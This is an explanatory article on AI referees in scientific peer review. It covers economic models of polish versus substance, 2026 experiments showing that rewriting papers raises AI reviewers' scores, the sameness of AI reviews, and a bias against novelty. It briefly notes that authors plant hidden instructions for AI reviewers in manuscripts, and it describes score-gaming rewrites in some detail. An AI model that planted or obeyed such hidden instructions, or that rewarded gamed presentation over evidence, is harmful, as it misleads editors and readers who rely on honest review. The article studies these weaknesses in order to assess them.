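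Another mistake is to act on a correlate of replication instead of a cause. Studies that replicated tended to use more detailed and confident language than those that didn't. If an editor responded by telling authors to write more confidently, their papers would sound more confident but replicate no more often.

Finally, authors may manipulate the score deliberately. Some have put hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, which most conferences forbid. But authors can also raise a score by openly rewriting the paper, which breaks no rule. Averaging several runs of the referee wouldn't help against a rewrite that raises the score in every run.

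### A model of substance and polish

Computer scientists study this last problem as "strategic classification", a name from a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. An evaluator chooses a scoring rule, and the people being scored then put effort into changing themselves to score better. A small model shows how AI affects such a rule by making writing easier.

Suppose a referee gives a paper one point for each unit of substance, such as better data or a more careful analysis, and one point for each unit of polish. A point is worth ten hours of work to the author. Once she has x units of substance, another takes x hours, and once she has y units of polish, another takes 5y hours. She stops adding each when the next unit would take ten hours, so she supplies 10 units of substance and 2 of polish, and the paper scores 12. If AI then lets her add polish in a tenth of the time, she supplies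 20 units of polish and the same 10 units of substance, and the paper scores 30.

If every author did exactly this, an editor could subtract 18 from each score and lose no information. But authors differ in how much polish they add. Suppose substance has a standard deviation of 2 units across papers, polish has one of 0.5, and the two are unrelated. The score's correlation with substance is then 2 / √(2² + 0.5²), or 0.97. If everyone's polish grows tenfold, its standard deviation grows to 5, and the correlation falls to 0.37. The correlation falls less if the best researchers also produce the most polished papers, because polish is then evidence of substance.

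So far, substance itself hasn't changed. It can fall if polishing uses time that the author would otherwise spend on research. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, model this with a cost function that, for an author of average ability, comes to

cost = ½ × (a × x² + 2c × x × y + b × y²)

Here a and b set how much time substance and polish take, and c is how strongly they compete for the author's time. Each point is still worth ten hours, so the author does best when a × x + c × y = 10 and c × x + b × y = 10. The table uses c = 0.2.

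| | Substance | Polish | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI (a = 1, b = 5) | 9.7 | 1.6 | 11.3 |
| Polish ten times cheaper (a = 1, b = 0.5) | 6.5 | 17.4 | 23.9 |
| Substance also half the price (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 14.3 | 14.3 | 28.6 |

When AI makes only polishing easier, the score doubles while substance falls by a third. But if AI also halves the effort that substantive work takes, for instance by writing the analysis code, authors do more of it than they did before AI. Bichler and Gopal expect a limit to this benefit, because somebody still has to come up with a good question and interpret the answer. They also point out that if polishing takes none of the author's time (c = 0), making it easier doesn't reduce substance. Whether AI writing tools harm research therefore depends partly on how many hours authors spend using them.

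### Can rewriting raise an AI reviewer's score?

The model assumes that referees reward polish. Four experiments in 2026 tested whether AI reviewers reward it. Baumann, Pei and colleagues, in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had a language model rewrite each paper once after seeing an AI review of it. Hatzel and colleagues had a model make superficial edits over ten rounds of review. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed only the abstract. Yang, Sha and colleagues, in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, tested what they call presentation-only revisions. A model could rewrite a paper's framing and discussion over as many as eight rounds but had to leave its data, equations and results alone.

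| Experiment | Papers | AI reviewers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | 60 from a machine-learning conference | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average gain of 0.45 points out of 10 |
| Hatzel and colleagues | 984 from computational linguistics | Qwen3.6-35B | 36% of scores rose and 22% fell |
| Li and colleagues | 80 rejected conference papers | GPT 5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash | About 38% of papers gained significantly |
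| Yang and colleagues | Over 500 AI preprints | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini | Average gain of 1.21 points out of 10 |

After ten rounds of editing, 36% of papers scored higher (second row). But when Hatzel and colleagues rescored unedited papers as a control, 27% of the scores rose and 28% fell, so editing raised the share of papers with a higher score by only nine percentage points. The average gain was small, at 0.20 standard deviations, though it reached 0.32 for papers that human reviewers had rejected. Scores improved less when the model was allowed to invent evidence than when it was restricted to superficial edits. The researchers suggest that the model's safety training kept it from inventing much, or that the new material clashed with the rest of the paper.

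They also tried instructions modelled on those of Baumann and colleagues, leaving out the parts that might invite more than cosmetic changes, and found no significant gain. This raises doubt about whether the 0.45 points came from style alone, because Baumann and colleagues told their model to resolve every weakness and add missing content. But the model couldn't run new experiments, and Baumann's team reports that most of its changes were stylistic and that the more substantive ones were mostly interpretations the results didn't support. A reviewer shouldn't have rewarded those either. The result held up across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

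Li and colleagues changed much less of each paper, rewriting only the abstract, which was about 3.5% of the text. They compared eight AI reviews of each paper before the change with eight after it, and counted a success only if the scores were significantly higher. They tried three rewriting strategies and tested each at the 5% level, so chance alone could produce successes for up to 15% of papers. The 38% they found is well above that. They report average gains of 1.31 points from Gemini and 0.88 from GPT, but these figures cover only the successes. If the other papers gained nothing on average, the average gain across all papers would be about 0.5 points from Gemini and 0.3 from GPT, close to the gain from rewriting the whole paper once.

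The method worked less well on 20 papers that *Nature Communications* had already published. Four scored significantly higher when Gemini was the reviewer. One did when GPT was, which is the number a test at the 5% level would be expected to produce by chance. These papers were about twice as long, so the abstract was a smaller part of what the reviewer read.

Yang and colleagues report much larger gains, with 75.1% of papers rising by at least one point. Some of this must be selection on noise, because their method kept the best version from as many as eight rounds. But scores for the same paper typically varied by only 0.1 to 0.3 points between reviews, so choosing the highest of eight three-review averages would add only about 0.2 points. Repeated feedback seems to explain much more. When the team tried the single-rewrite method of Baumann and colleagues, scores rose by only 0.25 to 0.33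 points. A system that revised papers for eight rounds without adapting its strategy to the reviewer's weak spots gained 0.55 to 0.90 points, more than half of what the full method achieved on the same papers. An author who keeps revising until an AI reviewer gives a high score could therefore get much of the benefit without intending to game the review.

The revisions may have changed the science. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which, and judged that only 20 pairs had the same scientific content. The experimental set-up scored 1.93 out of 2 for similarity, but the main claims scored only 0.97. Yang and colleagues see this as a difference in framing, but a paper that claims more on the same evidence has changed in a way that matters to readers, so "presentation-only" understates some of these revisions. The higher scores are also harder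 to defend, because a good referee would mark a paper down for overclaiming.

In one case, the reviewer gave a paper 3 out of 10 and criticized it for using only two datasets. After the revision, it gave the paper 6 and praised the same two datasets as part of a comprehensive validation, while still listing the narrow scope as a weakness. In general, the AI reviewers' view of a paper's strengths improved in 86% of rounds, but their criticism became harsher in 32%. Real gaps in the evidence also limited the gains, with scores for such papers levelling off at around 5.0 to 5.5, just short of the 6 that means a marginal accept.

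An author can raise a paper's score without knowing which model a journal uses. On a subset of papers, Yang and colleagues found that scores rose by an average of 1.42 points when the same model guided the revisions and reviewed the result, and by 0.88 when a different model reviewed it. The gain was only 0.13 in the weakest pairing. Keeping the model secret would therefore give a journal a little protection.

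All four teams used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Better models may be less easily swayed as referees, but they may also be better at rewriting papers to raise their scores.

### Would human referees be swayed too?

None of the four experiments showed the revised papers to human referees. Li and colleagues assume that experts would find the original and revised versions about equally good, which a test would need to establish. Hatzel and colleagues say they can't tell whether people would also score the revised papers higher, and they call for a study in which human reviewers see both versions.

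The closest evidence is an experiment by Feld and colleagues (2024), which Bichler and Gopal describe. Economists rated working papers higher after language editing and were more willing to recommend them for a conference. So people respond to presentation too. But the editing may have helped the economists see what the papers contributed, in which case the higher ratings were partly deserved.

A direct test could be fairly small. Editors could randomly send referees the original or the revised version of a paper. If referees' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 140 reviews of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. Comparing versions of the same paper would reduce the number needed.

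Even if people turn out to be just as easily swayed, AI referees would still be easier to exploit, because an author can consult one as often as she likes. Yang and colleagues' method could collect 27 AI reviews of a single paper, three at the start and three after each of eight rounds. No author gets that many attempts with a journal's own referees. Baumann and colleagues add that what impresses one human reviewer may not impress the next, while a single rewriting strategy raised the scores that several models gave.

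### The significance threshold

Something similar has happened with statistical significance. Journals have long preferred results with a p-value below 0.05, which gave researchers a reason to look for them. Suppose study plans have no effect, and the psychologist measures five unrelated outcomes, such as exam scores, attendance and sleep. The chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If she reports only that one, readers will think the chance of a false alarm was 5%. She may do this without meaning to deceive anyone, if she comes to believe this outcome was the one she cared about all along.

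Yet decades of gaming didn't make p-values useless. In the replications that Gordon and colleagues pooled, a single p-value cut-off still predicted the outcomes as well as the prediction markets did. A measure can evidently remain useful despite a good deal of gaming, especially if readers consider how far a result is from the threshold and not just which side it is on.

There are two reasons to be more cautious about AI scores. The p-values in those replications came from researchers who already knew that journals wanted significance, so their predictive power was measured after authors had adapted, but most evidence on AI referees comes from papers that weren't written with AI referees in mind. Adapting is also much quicker now. Searching for a significant result takes data and an analyst's time, while Li and colleagues optimised an abstract in about five minutes for about a dollar.

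### How research and review could drag each other down

The experiments measure how AI reviewers respond to a rewritten paper, but not how authors change their research once they know about those responses. So far, researchers have only modeled that change. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a community in which authors and reviewers each choose between two ways of working. Authors can do acceptance-oriented research, planned around what reviewers reward, or exploratory research, which is riskier and takes twice the resources. Reviewers can check papers carefully or do proxy review, which relies on easily observed signs of quality. People or machines can do either kind of review.

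In their main example, careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-oriented ones, while proxy reviewers accept 45% and 65%. If an author gains 1 from an acceptance, and loses 0.2 by doing exploratory research or 0.1 by doing acceptance-oriented research, the average payoffs are as follows.

| | Careful review | Proxy review |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory research | 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 |
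| Acceptance-oriented research | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 |

Authors do better with exploratory research as long as fewer than a quarter of reviews are proxy reviews. Reviewers find careful checking worthwhile as long as fewer than half of authors do acceptance-oriented research, which adds to reviewers' workload. The community therefore tends to end up with either exploratory research and careful review or acceptance-oriented research and proxy review. In the second state, neither side gains by changing alone, because an author who switches to exploratory research gets more rejections and a reviewer who starts checking carefully takes on extra work for too little reward.

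Counting publications wouldn't reveal the difference, since reviewers accept 65% of papers in both states. If an accepted acceptance-oriented paper has 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39. But the 60% is an assumption, and when Liu and colleagues set it at 120% instead, the value per submission rises to 0.78 with no change in anyone's behavior. They chose all the numbers for illustration, so the model shows how a bad state could sustain itself but gives little evidence of how likely such a state is.

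The example suggests that better reviewing might not be enough. If AI lets acceptance-oriented authors submit two papers for every one an exploratory author submits, they earn 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 under careful review, compared with 0.45 for exploratory authors. Even a community that starts with careful reviewers would then drift towards acceptance-oriented research.

### What a journal certifies when papers are cheap

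Bichler and Gopal look at the problem from the journal's side. In their model, an accepted paper has passed technical checks, and accountable experts have also judged it significant. Since AI can do much of the checking, the experts' endorsement is what a journal adds to a platform that only runs checks. The question is whether the endorsement leads authors to do more substantive work. If substance is all that counts, it does when

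reviewers' weight on polish / reviewers' weight on substance < b / c

where b and c are the cost of polish and its competition with substance for the author's time, as before. In the earlier example, b / c was 25 before AI and 2.5 after polish became ten times cheaper. If polish became 50 times cheaper but still took up the author's time, the limit would be 0.5. A journal whose reviewers give polish three quarters of the weight they give substance would once have encouraged substantive work and would now discourage it, although the reviewers hadn't changed at all.

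In the model, reviewers have a reason to keep rewarding polish even when every paper has it, because abler authors still produce more of it, so it remains a clue to substance. Considering polish helps reviewers judge the papers in front of them, but it also encourages authors to spend more time on it. A journal may therefore do better by committing to ignore polish, even though it will then judge some papers less accurately.

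The endorsement can also lose credibility. Suppose reviewers can't tell weak AI-written papers from genuine contributions and accept both at the same rate. With 900 genuine submissions and 100 weak ones, 90% of accepted papers are genuine. If the number of weak submissions rises to 600, the share drops to 60%. Acceptance is then worth less to good authors, and they wait longer for a decision because the reviewers are busier. If 500 of the genuine submissions go elsewhere, the share falls to 40%, which gives the remaining good authors more reason to leave.

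The damage may persist after the flood of weak submissions subsides. If 100 weak submissions and only 50 genuine ones remain, a third of accepted papers are genuine, and no author can change that share much by returning alone. This collapse can happen only if reviewers accept some of the weak papers. Otherwise, the journal just gets slower. A flood of submissions is at least plausible, since Bichler and Gopal cite a rise of about 42% at the journal *Organization Science* after the release of ChatGPT.

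Neither model has been fitted to data on how authors divide their time, the evidence most needed to decide how worried to be.

### When adaptation is welcome

Writing for a score can improve research. Suppose a referee gives higher scores to studies with larger samples, so the psychologist recruits 800 students for her study-plan experiment instead of 120. If planning really adds 1.8 points to exam scores, her chance of getting a significant result rises from about 23% to 89%. Readers get much better evidence, even if she cares only about the score. Likewise, if sharing data and code raises a paper's score, other people can check more papers.

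Even these incentives have side effects. Rewarding large samples favours questions that researchers can study cheaply online over questions about rare diseases. If the referee rewards shared data, researchers may post files that nobody can use, unless the referee also tries to run the analysis.

Better writing deserves some reward, because a clear paper is more useful than a muddled one. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make papers more readable, but reply that the rewrites in their experiment were meant to please the AI reviewer and added no evidence. Li and colleagues' results support them. After the abstracts changed, scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, although the experiments and analyses were the same. That is much more of a problem than extra credit for presentation alone would be. The new abstracts were also no more fluent by the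 team's measure, which was how predictable the text was to an older language model.

Whether a reward improves research or just encourages gaming depends largely on how hard it is to fake a signal of quality. A useful signal is much easier to produce for an author who did the work than for one who didn't. A $5,000 submission fee would fail this test because it would be expensive for everyone, and paying it would reveal more about an author's budget than about her findings.

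| Signal | What it takes to fake |
|---|---|
| Clear, confident writing | About a dollar and a few minutes |
| A small p-value | Little, unless the author had to register her analysis in advance |
| A large sample | Little, unless the author has to share the data |
| Data and code that reproduce the results | A false dataset that stands up to inspection |
| A successful replication by another team | The other team's help |

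Shared data and code do well by this standard because an honest author already has them, and referees need them. Liu and colleagues describe an audit of AI-run research in which auditors detected problems with 53.7% accuracy from the manuscripts alone and 81.5% when they also had files from the research process. Bichler and Gopal report an even weaker result for text alone. In a journal founded by AI agents, referees flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

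The entries in the table will change as AI improves, since a model that can write a convincing paper may soon be able to invent a convincing dataset. A replication by an independent team should stay hard to fake for longer, but it is too expensive to require for every paper. A forecaster that relies on wording will probably lose accuracy sooner than one that relies on sample size and shared data, even if the two are equally accurate on older papers.

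## Do AI referees narrow what science gets done?

When a journal rejects a paper, its authors can usually try another journal with different referees. This matters most for unusual work, which many referees dislike and a few love. If most journals used the same AI referee, a second journal would tend to reach the same verdict as the first. Papers that the AI underrated would then struggle to get published anywhere, even if no authors tailored their papers to score well.

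Suppose one referee in five would accept an unusual paper, and its author will submit it to up to five journals. If the referees are independent, the chance that all five reject it is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the paper has a 67% chance of being accepted somewhere. If all five journals use the same referee, they all give the same answer, and the chance of acceptance is 20%. If three journals share a referee and the other two each have their own, the chance is 49%.

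This would not show up in any journal's own records, because each journal would still favour one such paper in five. However, the 67% is a best case for human referees, because in a small field the same few specialists may referee for every journal, and specialists who trained together may have similar tastes.

### How a better referee can make every journal worse off

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. People usually worry that the algorithm will fail for all of them at once when conditions change. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can also make decisions worse under ordinary conditions, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

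In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring the best remaining candidate on their lists. To apply this to journals, suppose two journals each have room for one more paper, and three papers are available, one of them outstanding.

| Referee | Ranks the outstanding paper first | Ranks it second | Ranks it last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each journal's own referee | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| The AI referee | 65% | 20% | 15% |

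If both journals use the AI, they take the top two papers from a single ranking, so one of them gets the outstanding paper 85% of the time. If each uses its own referee, the journal that chooses first gets it 60% of the time. When that journal misses it, the other picks it 70% of the time, because its referee independently ranks the outstanding paper first 60% of the time and second to the paper already taken another 10%. One of the two journals therefore gets it 88% of the time (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70).

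Yet each journal has a reason to switch to the AI. This table gives a journal's own chance of getting the outstanding paper.

| | Rival uses its own referee | Rival uses the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Journal uses its own referee | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| Journal uses the AI | 47.5% | 42.5% |

Each journal does better with the AI whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and each ends up with 42.5% instead of 44%. Readers would do best if one journal used the AI and the other didn't, because the outstanding paper would then get published about 90% of the time.

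The loss in this example is small, and so are the losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate for realistic cases. In one case with three candidates, sharing the algorithm lowers the total value of the firms' hires by about 4%. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. If the AI ranked the outstanding paper last only 10% of the time, two journals that shared the AI would publish that paper 90% of the time. The result also depends on the kind of mistakes referees make, and under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there.

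These results are reassuring about average quality, but less so about scientific progress if much of it comes from a few papers that most referees would have rejected. Kleinberg and Raghavan also point out that the damage could be hard to notice because there would be no visible failure.

### How alike are AI reviews?

The danger depends on whether AI referees write similar reviews. Baumann and colleagues tested this by comparing reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. They used a program to convert each review into a vector, or list of numbers, so that reviews with similar wording and content had similar vectors. They then calculated the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

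Across 60 papers, the conference's human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811, compared with 0.882 for reviews by AI agents. For scale, the conference's reviews of different papers had a similarity of 0.470. Human reviews were therefore 0.34 more similar when they were about the same paper, and AI reviews of the same paper were more similar by another 0.07.

AI reviews of different papers were also more alike, with similarity scores of 0.646 for GPT-5.1 and 0.553 for Claude, partly because they repeated stock phrases. Claude used "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1% of papers.

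The effect was much weaker among the reviews that ICLR actually received. Baumann and colleagues examined all 75,800 reviews, and a detector had labelled about a fifth of them as fully AI-generated. Across different papers, those reviews had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the rest. Real reviewers presumably used many models and prompts, whereas the agents all had the same prompt. The real reviews are therefore better evidence of what is happening now, but the experiment with agents is a better guide to what would happen if journals shared one tool.

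The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another, about the same as the correlation between two human reviewers implied by the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, so by this measure AI reviewers don't agree unusually often. But their scores correlated at only 0.15 with human scores, so they seem to agree about different things than people do.

Text similarity reflects style as well as substance, so two reviews written in the same bland prose could look alike even if they raise different objections. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, avoided this problem by comparing individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Two criticisms matched if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. For example, an objection to missing error bars in a figure wouldn't match an objection to the figure's colours.

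When the team paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each from another, 21% of the pairs matched, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. These percentages exaggerate the gap because the AI reviews had about four criticisms each and the human ones about nine, and longer lists produce many more unrelated pairs. By a rough calculation, a typical AI criticism still had three times as many matches in another AI's review (0.9) as a typical human criticism had in another human's (0.3).

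However, an AI reviewer's criticisms matched a human's only slightly more often than another human's did (5% of pairs). Kim and colleagues conclude that replacing one human on a panel with an AI barely reduces the panel's diversity, but that using only AIs would reduce it a lot. This fits the two-journal example, in which a mixture did best. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised, and experts judged 82% of those correct.

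Reviews at real conferences are already becoming more alike. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used an AI model to list the problems in each review and match them across reviews of the same paper. Overlap is the number of shared problems divided by the length of the shorter list. If one review lists five problems, another lists eight and they share one, the overlap is 20%. Average overlap at ICLR rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027.

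AI use probably explains some of this rise. In those two years, two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Style can't explain much of that gap, because having an AI rewrite human reviews without changing their content raised overlap by less than one percentage point. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have taken ideas from an AI and put them in their own words.

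So far, authors haven't lost much. In 2027, a third review of a paper raised an average of 5.46 problems that the first two hadn't, down from 6.12 in 2026. Gusev also cites a randomised trial at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, in which allowing reviewers limited use of language models left scores and decisions almost unchanged.

### Do AI referees undervalue unusual work?

Agreement among AI referees would do little harm if they all recognised unusual papers that deserved publication. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) examined this by comparing AI and human ratings with what later happened to the papers. Nine models, including Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss-120b, were given the full text of papers from a collection of about 28,000 with public reviews.

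The models were far too generous. Their average ratings ran from 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10, while human ratings mostly fell between 3 and 7. The models were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that people rated 3 or lower and by about one point or less on papers rated 7 or higher, but a model that gave every paper an 8 would show much the same pattern. The correlation between AI and human ratings was only about 0.15.

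For some papers, the researchers had measures of later influence and originality. One was a disruption index, which is high when a paper sends research in a new direction and low when it develops existing work.

| Correlation with ratings | Human reviewers | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Citations after five years | 0.14 | 0.21 (gpt-oss-120b) |
| Novelty | −0.10 | 0.04 to 0.10 (most models) |
| Conventionality | −0.13 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
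| Disruption | −0.09 | −0.21 (gpt-oss-120b) |

Both humans and models gave lower ratings to more disruptive papers, but gpt-oss-120b marked them down more strongly. It was also slightly better than people at predicting citations. An editor who relied on it might therefore publish more papers that become popular and fewer that change a field's direction. Ratings correlated positively with both novelty and conventionality, which is possible because a paper can have one surprising idea in an otherwise familiar framework.

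All of these correlations are weak. Even a correlation of −0.21 means disruption accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. The model's advantage in predicting citations may also come partly from memory, since papers old enough to have five years of citations could be widely discussed in its training data.

Much better models have since replaced all nine. Stricter instructions and more time to reason also partly fixed the inflated scores, cutting gpt-oss-120b's average error from 1.88 points to 1.13 on a smaller set of papers. Today's models may not share these faults, but newer tests don't fully rule them out.

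In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rated 300 ICLR papers. All three gave higher ratings to accepted papers than to rejected ones. The OpenAI and Anthropic models gave ordinary papers ratings close to those of human reviewers, but they gave comparatively low ratings to papers the conference had chosen for talks. This is worrying if those papers were the most original, though a committee may choose a talk for other reasons.

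There is also some evidence from funding. Liu and colleagues describe a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which people were more likely to select proposals that human raters considered novel, but GPT-4o was not. They also cite a comparison in which language models focused more on technical validity and less on novelty than human experts did.

AI referees don't all treat novelty the same way, though. *PRISM* (2026) found that one AI reviewing system called a paper's contribution novel in 83% of its claims about novelty, and another did so in 41%. Human reviewers were in between, at 62%. Journals using different systems would therefore judge novelty quite differently, while a single system used by all of them would have a great deal of influence over which work counts as novel.

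A shared preference could also change which subjects get published. *Homogenization or Epistemic Pluralism* simulated review panels for a large computer science conference with different proportions of human and AI reviewers. As the share of AI reviewers rose, the panels shifted toward applied topics and away from foundational and critical work. One conference could reasonably prefer applied work, but if every conference shifted the same way, researchers who do foundational work would have fewer places to publish.

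No one has yet tested whether current models recognise disruptive papers. Such a test is difficult to run because the models' training data may reveal which older papers proved disruptive, and it will take several years to learn which new ones are.

### Human panels penalise novelty too

Human referees are not a neutral standard for judging AI referees. In an experiment at a leading medical research university, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues recruited 142 faculty members to evaluate 150 grant proposals (*The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, 2012). They made 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs at random, so that novel proposals wouldn't systematically go to harsher judges. The results later appeared in a journal as *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016).

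Proposals that were one standard deviation more novel ranked 4.5 percentile points lower on average. A drop of that size can decide whether a proposal is funded, because funders often support only a small share of applicants. If a funder supports the top tenth, a proposal at the 92nd percentile would lose its grant if it dropped 4.5 points. Boudreau and colleagues found that doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of the penalty for novelty.

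An AI referee with the same average penalty would be no more biased than these evaluators. It could still do more harm if everyone used it, because human evaluators vary, and a novel proposal that one panel rejects may win support from the next. On the other hand, a funder can measure a single AI referee's penalty and try to correct it, which is much harder with thousands of reviewers who each serve once or twice.

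### When agreement helps

In the five-journal example, a shared referee is an advantage if the paper should not be published. Suppose a paper has a fatal error that each referee has a one-in-five chance of missing, and its author tries all five journals. The chance that at least one journal accepts it is 67% with independent referees and 20% with a shared referee. Consistency is therefore a merit when the question is whether a result is correct, because a second opinion that accepts an error has no value.

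A journal editor wants referees who make different mistakes. If each referee misses an error 20% of the time, three independent referees would all miss it less than 1% of the time, while three copies of one referee would all miss it 20% of the time. If journals share a referee, the same false alarm can also get a sound paper rejected at all of them. An author can answer a claim of error by showing that the calculation is right, but she has no comparable way to answer a judgment that her question is uninteresting.

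Baumann and colleagues make a similar argument against replacing human reviewers with AI for the sake of consistency. People's mistakes partly cancel out when an editor combines several reviews, while AI models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. In the team's experiment, the rewriting that raised AI reviewers' scores also made the papers more alike, increasing the average similarity between different papers' abstracts and introductions from 0.497 to 0.529.

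Developers can make AI reviews more varied. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents search the literature and question a paper, and different runs follow different leads. The system's reviews scored 0.31 on a measure of diversity, compared with 0.43 for human committees and 0.01 to 0.02 for models trained to write reviews. Adding more agents isn't enough if they communicate too much. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of agents generating ideas, heavy communication caused groups to settle on an answer too early.

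Training can also reduce the variety of AI reviews. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that models trained on AI-written reviews gave a narrower range of ratings and more similar comments. This could become a problem if developers train models on reviews from conferences where many reviewers already use AI. The experiment covered only one family of models and two rounds of training, and a small number of reference reviews partly restored the variety.

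Variety among AI referees is useful only if it reflects different knowledge or reasonable differences in taste. Adding random noise to a shared referee's scores would give unusual papers more chances, but it would also help bad papers with similar scores. It would be better to give AI referees different literature or different priorities, then check that each version still catches errors.

### Narrowing that starts with researchers

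Researchers' own use of AI can also narrow science, even if every referee is human. The main study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, accepted by *Nature*), examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences and used a language model to identify about 311,000 that had used AI methods. Most of the period it covered came before chatbots, so these methods were mainly older kinds of machine learning, such as image classifiers.

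In one study, researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. To measure breadth, the team placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects were close together, then measured how wide an area batches of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less area than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which the team interprets as many people working on the same popular problems without building on each other's work.

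Hao and colleagues found that AI research clustered in topics with plentiful data, and that a topic's original impact and funding priority mattered little. A biologist with a million labelled images can use machine learning more easily than one who studies a rare event with few records. If AI users also get more citations and lead their own teams sooner, ambitious researchers have a reason to move towards data-rich topics.

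The 4.63% figure comes from comparing papers that used AI with papers that didn't. AI papers were under 1% of the total, so the figure doesn't show that AI has made science as a whole narrower by that much. Papers that rely on any one technique might cover less ground than the rest of science, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. The study also contains no evidence about AI referees, although narrowing by AI tools and narrowing by AI referees could reinforce each other if the referees prefer the sort of work that the tools make easy.

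Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, explain how this might happen. As cheap and prestigious methods spread, scientists begin to ask the questions those methods can answer. When online studies became popular in the social sciences, for example, researchers relied more on self-reports and less on observing behaviour. Messeri and Crockett call the result a monoculture of knowing and warn that it comes with an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists think they are testing every possible hypothesis but test only those that suit their tools.

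Messeri and Crockett apply a related argument to AI referees, which they call Arbiters. A monoculture of knowers develops when one point of view replaces many. Science had a similar problem when nearly all scientists came from similar backgrounds and mistook their shared outlook for objectivity. An AI referee could bring the problem back, because it reflects the views of its developers and those in its training data but looks neutral. Messeri and Crockett think better models won't solve this, since people may trust a more impressive model more.

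Their article warns of narrowing but doesn't measure how much has occurred. Credibility scores are a plausible example of how it could happen. The SCORE replications excluded qualitative research, and most forecasters were trained on experiments and surveys with p-values. An ethnographer who spends two years in a village has no p-value to submit. If a funder began to require a replicability score, she might lose funding because the forecaster couldn't score her work, even if nobody had judged it weak.

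### What nobody has measured

There is good evidence that AI reviews resemble one another and some evidence that AI referees undervalue unusual work. Nobody seems to have shown that a field became narrower because its journals or funders adopted AI referees. The closest studies simulate panels or compare reviews. Similar reviews don't necessarily narrow a field, because a paper that gets three of them may still be accepted.

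Researchers could begin by tracking what happens to rejected papers. If AI referees are closing off second chances, papers that one journal rejects should become less likely to appear in another, and the drop should be largest for unusual papers. A funder could also randomly assign proposals to human panels or a shared AI referee, then compare the range of topics each supports.

Even that trial would miss the slowest effect, which is that scientists may never propose projects they expect to score badly. Those projects leave no manuscripts to count. To detect this effect, someone would have to spend years comparing whole fields that adopted AI referees at different times. Otherwise, a decline in the variety of topics could just as easily come from researchers' own use of AI.

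## What changes when scores decide publication and funding?

In late 2026, most conferences and funders either limit AI referees to an advisory role or exclude them. Very few let them decide. But a tool that officially only advises can still end a paper's or proposal's chances, as a British research network showed in September.

### Advice at conference scale

The largest use of AI referees so far was advisory. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added one labelled AI review to at least two human reviews for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced its reviews in less than a day for under $1 a paper. It examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, using tools to run code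 and search the web, then criticised and revised its own draft. It gave no scores or recommendations and didn't replace any human reviewers.

The organisers also surveyed authors, reviewers and committee members. Respondents rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in spotting technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2), but thought AI reviews overemphasised minor issues. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not, though people who liked them may have been more likely to respond.

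Even without a score, the AI reviews had some influence. Among reviewers and committee members, 55.6% said the AI review hadn't changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper and 13.8% said it had, though nobody knows how many of those changes were improvements.

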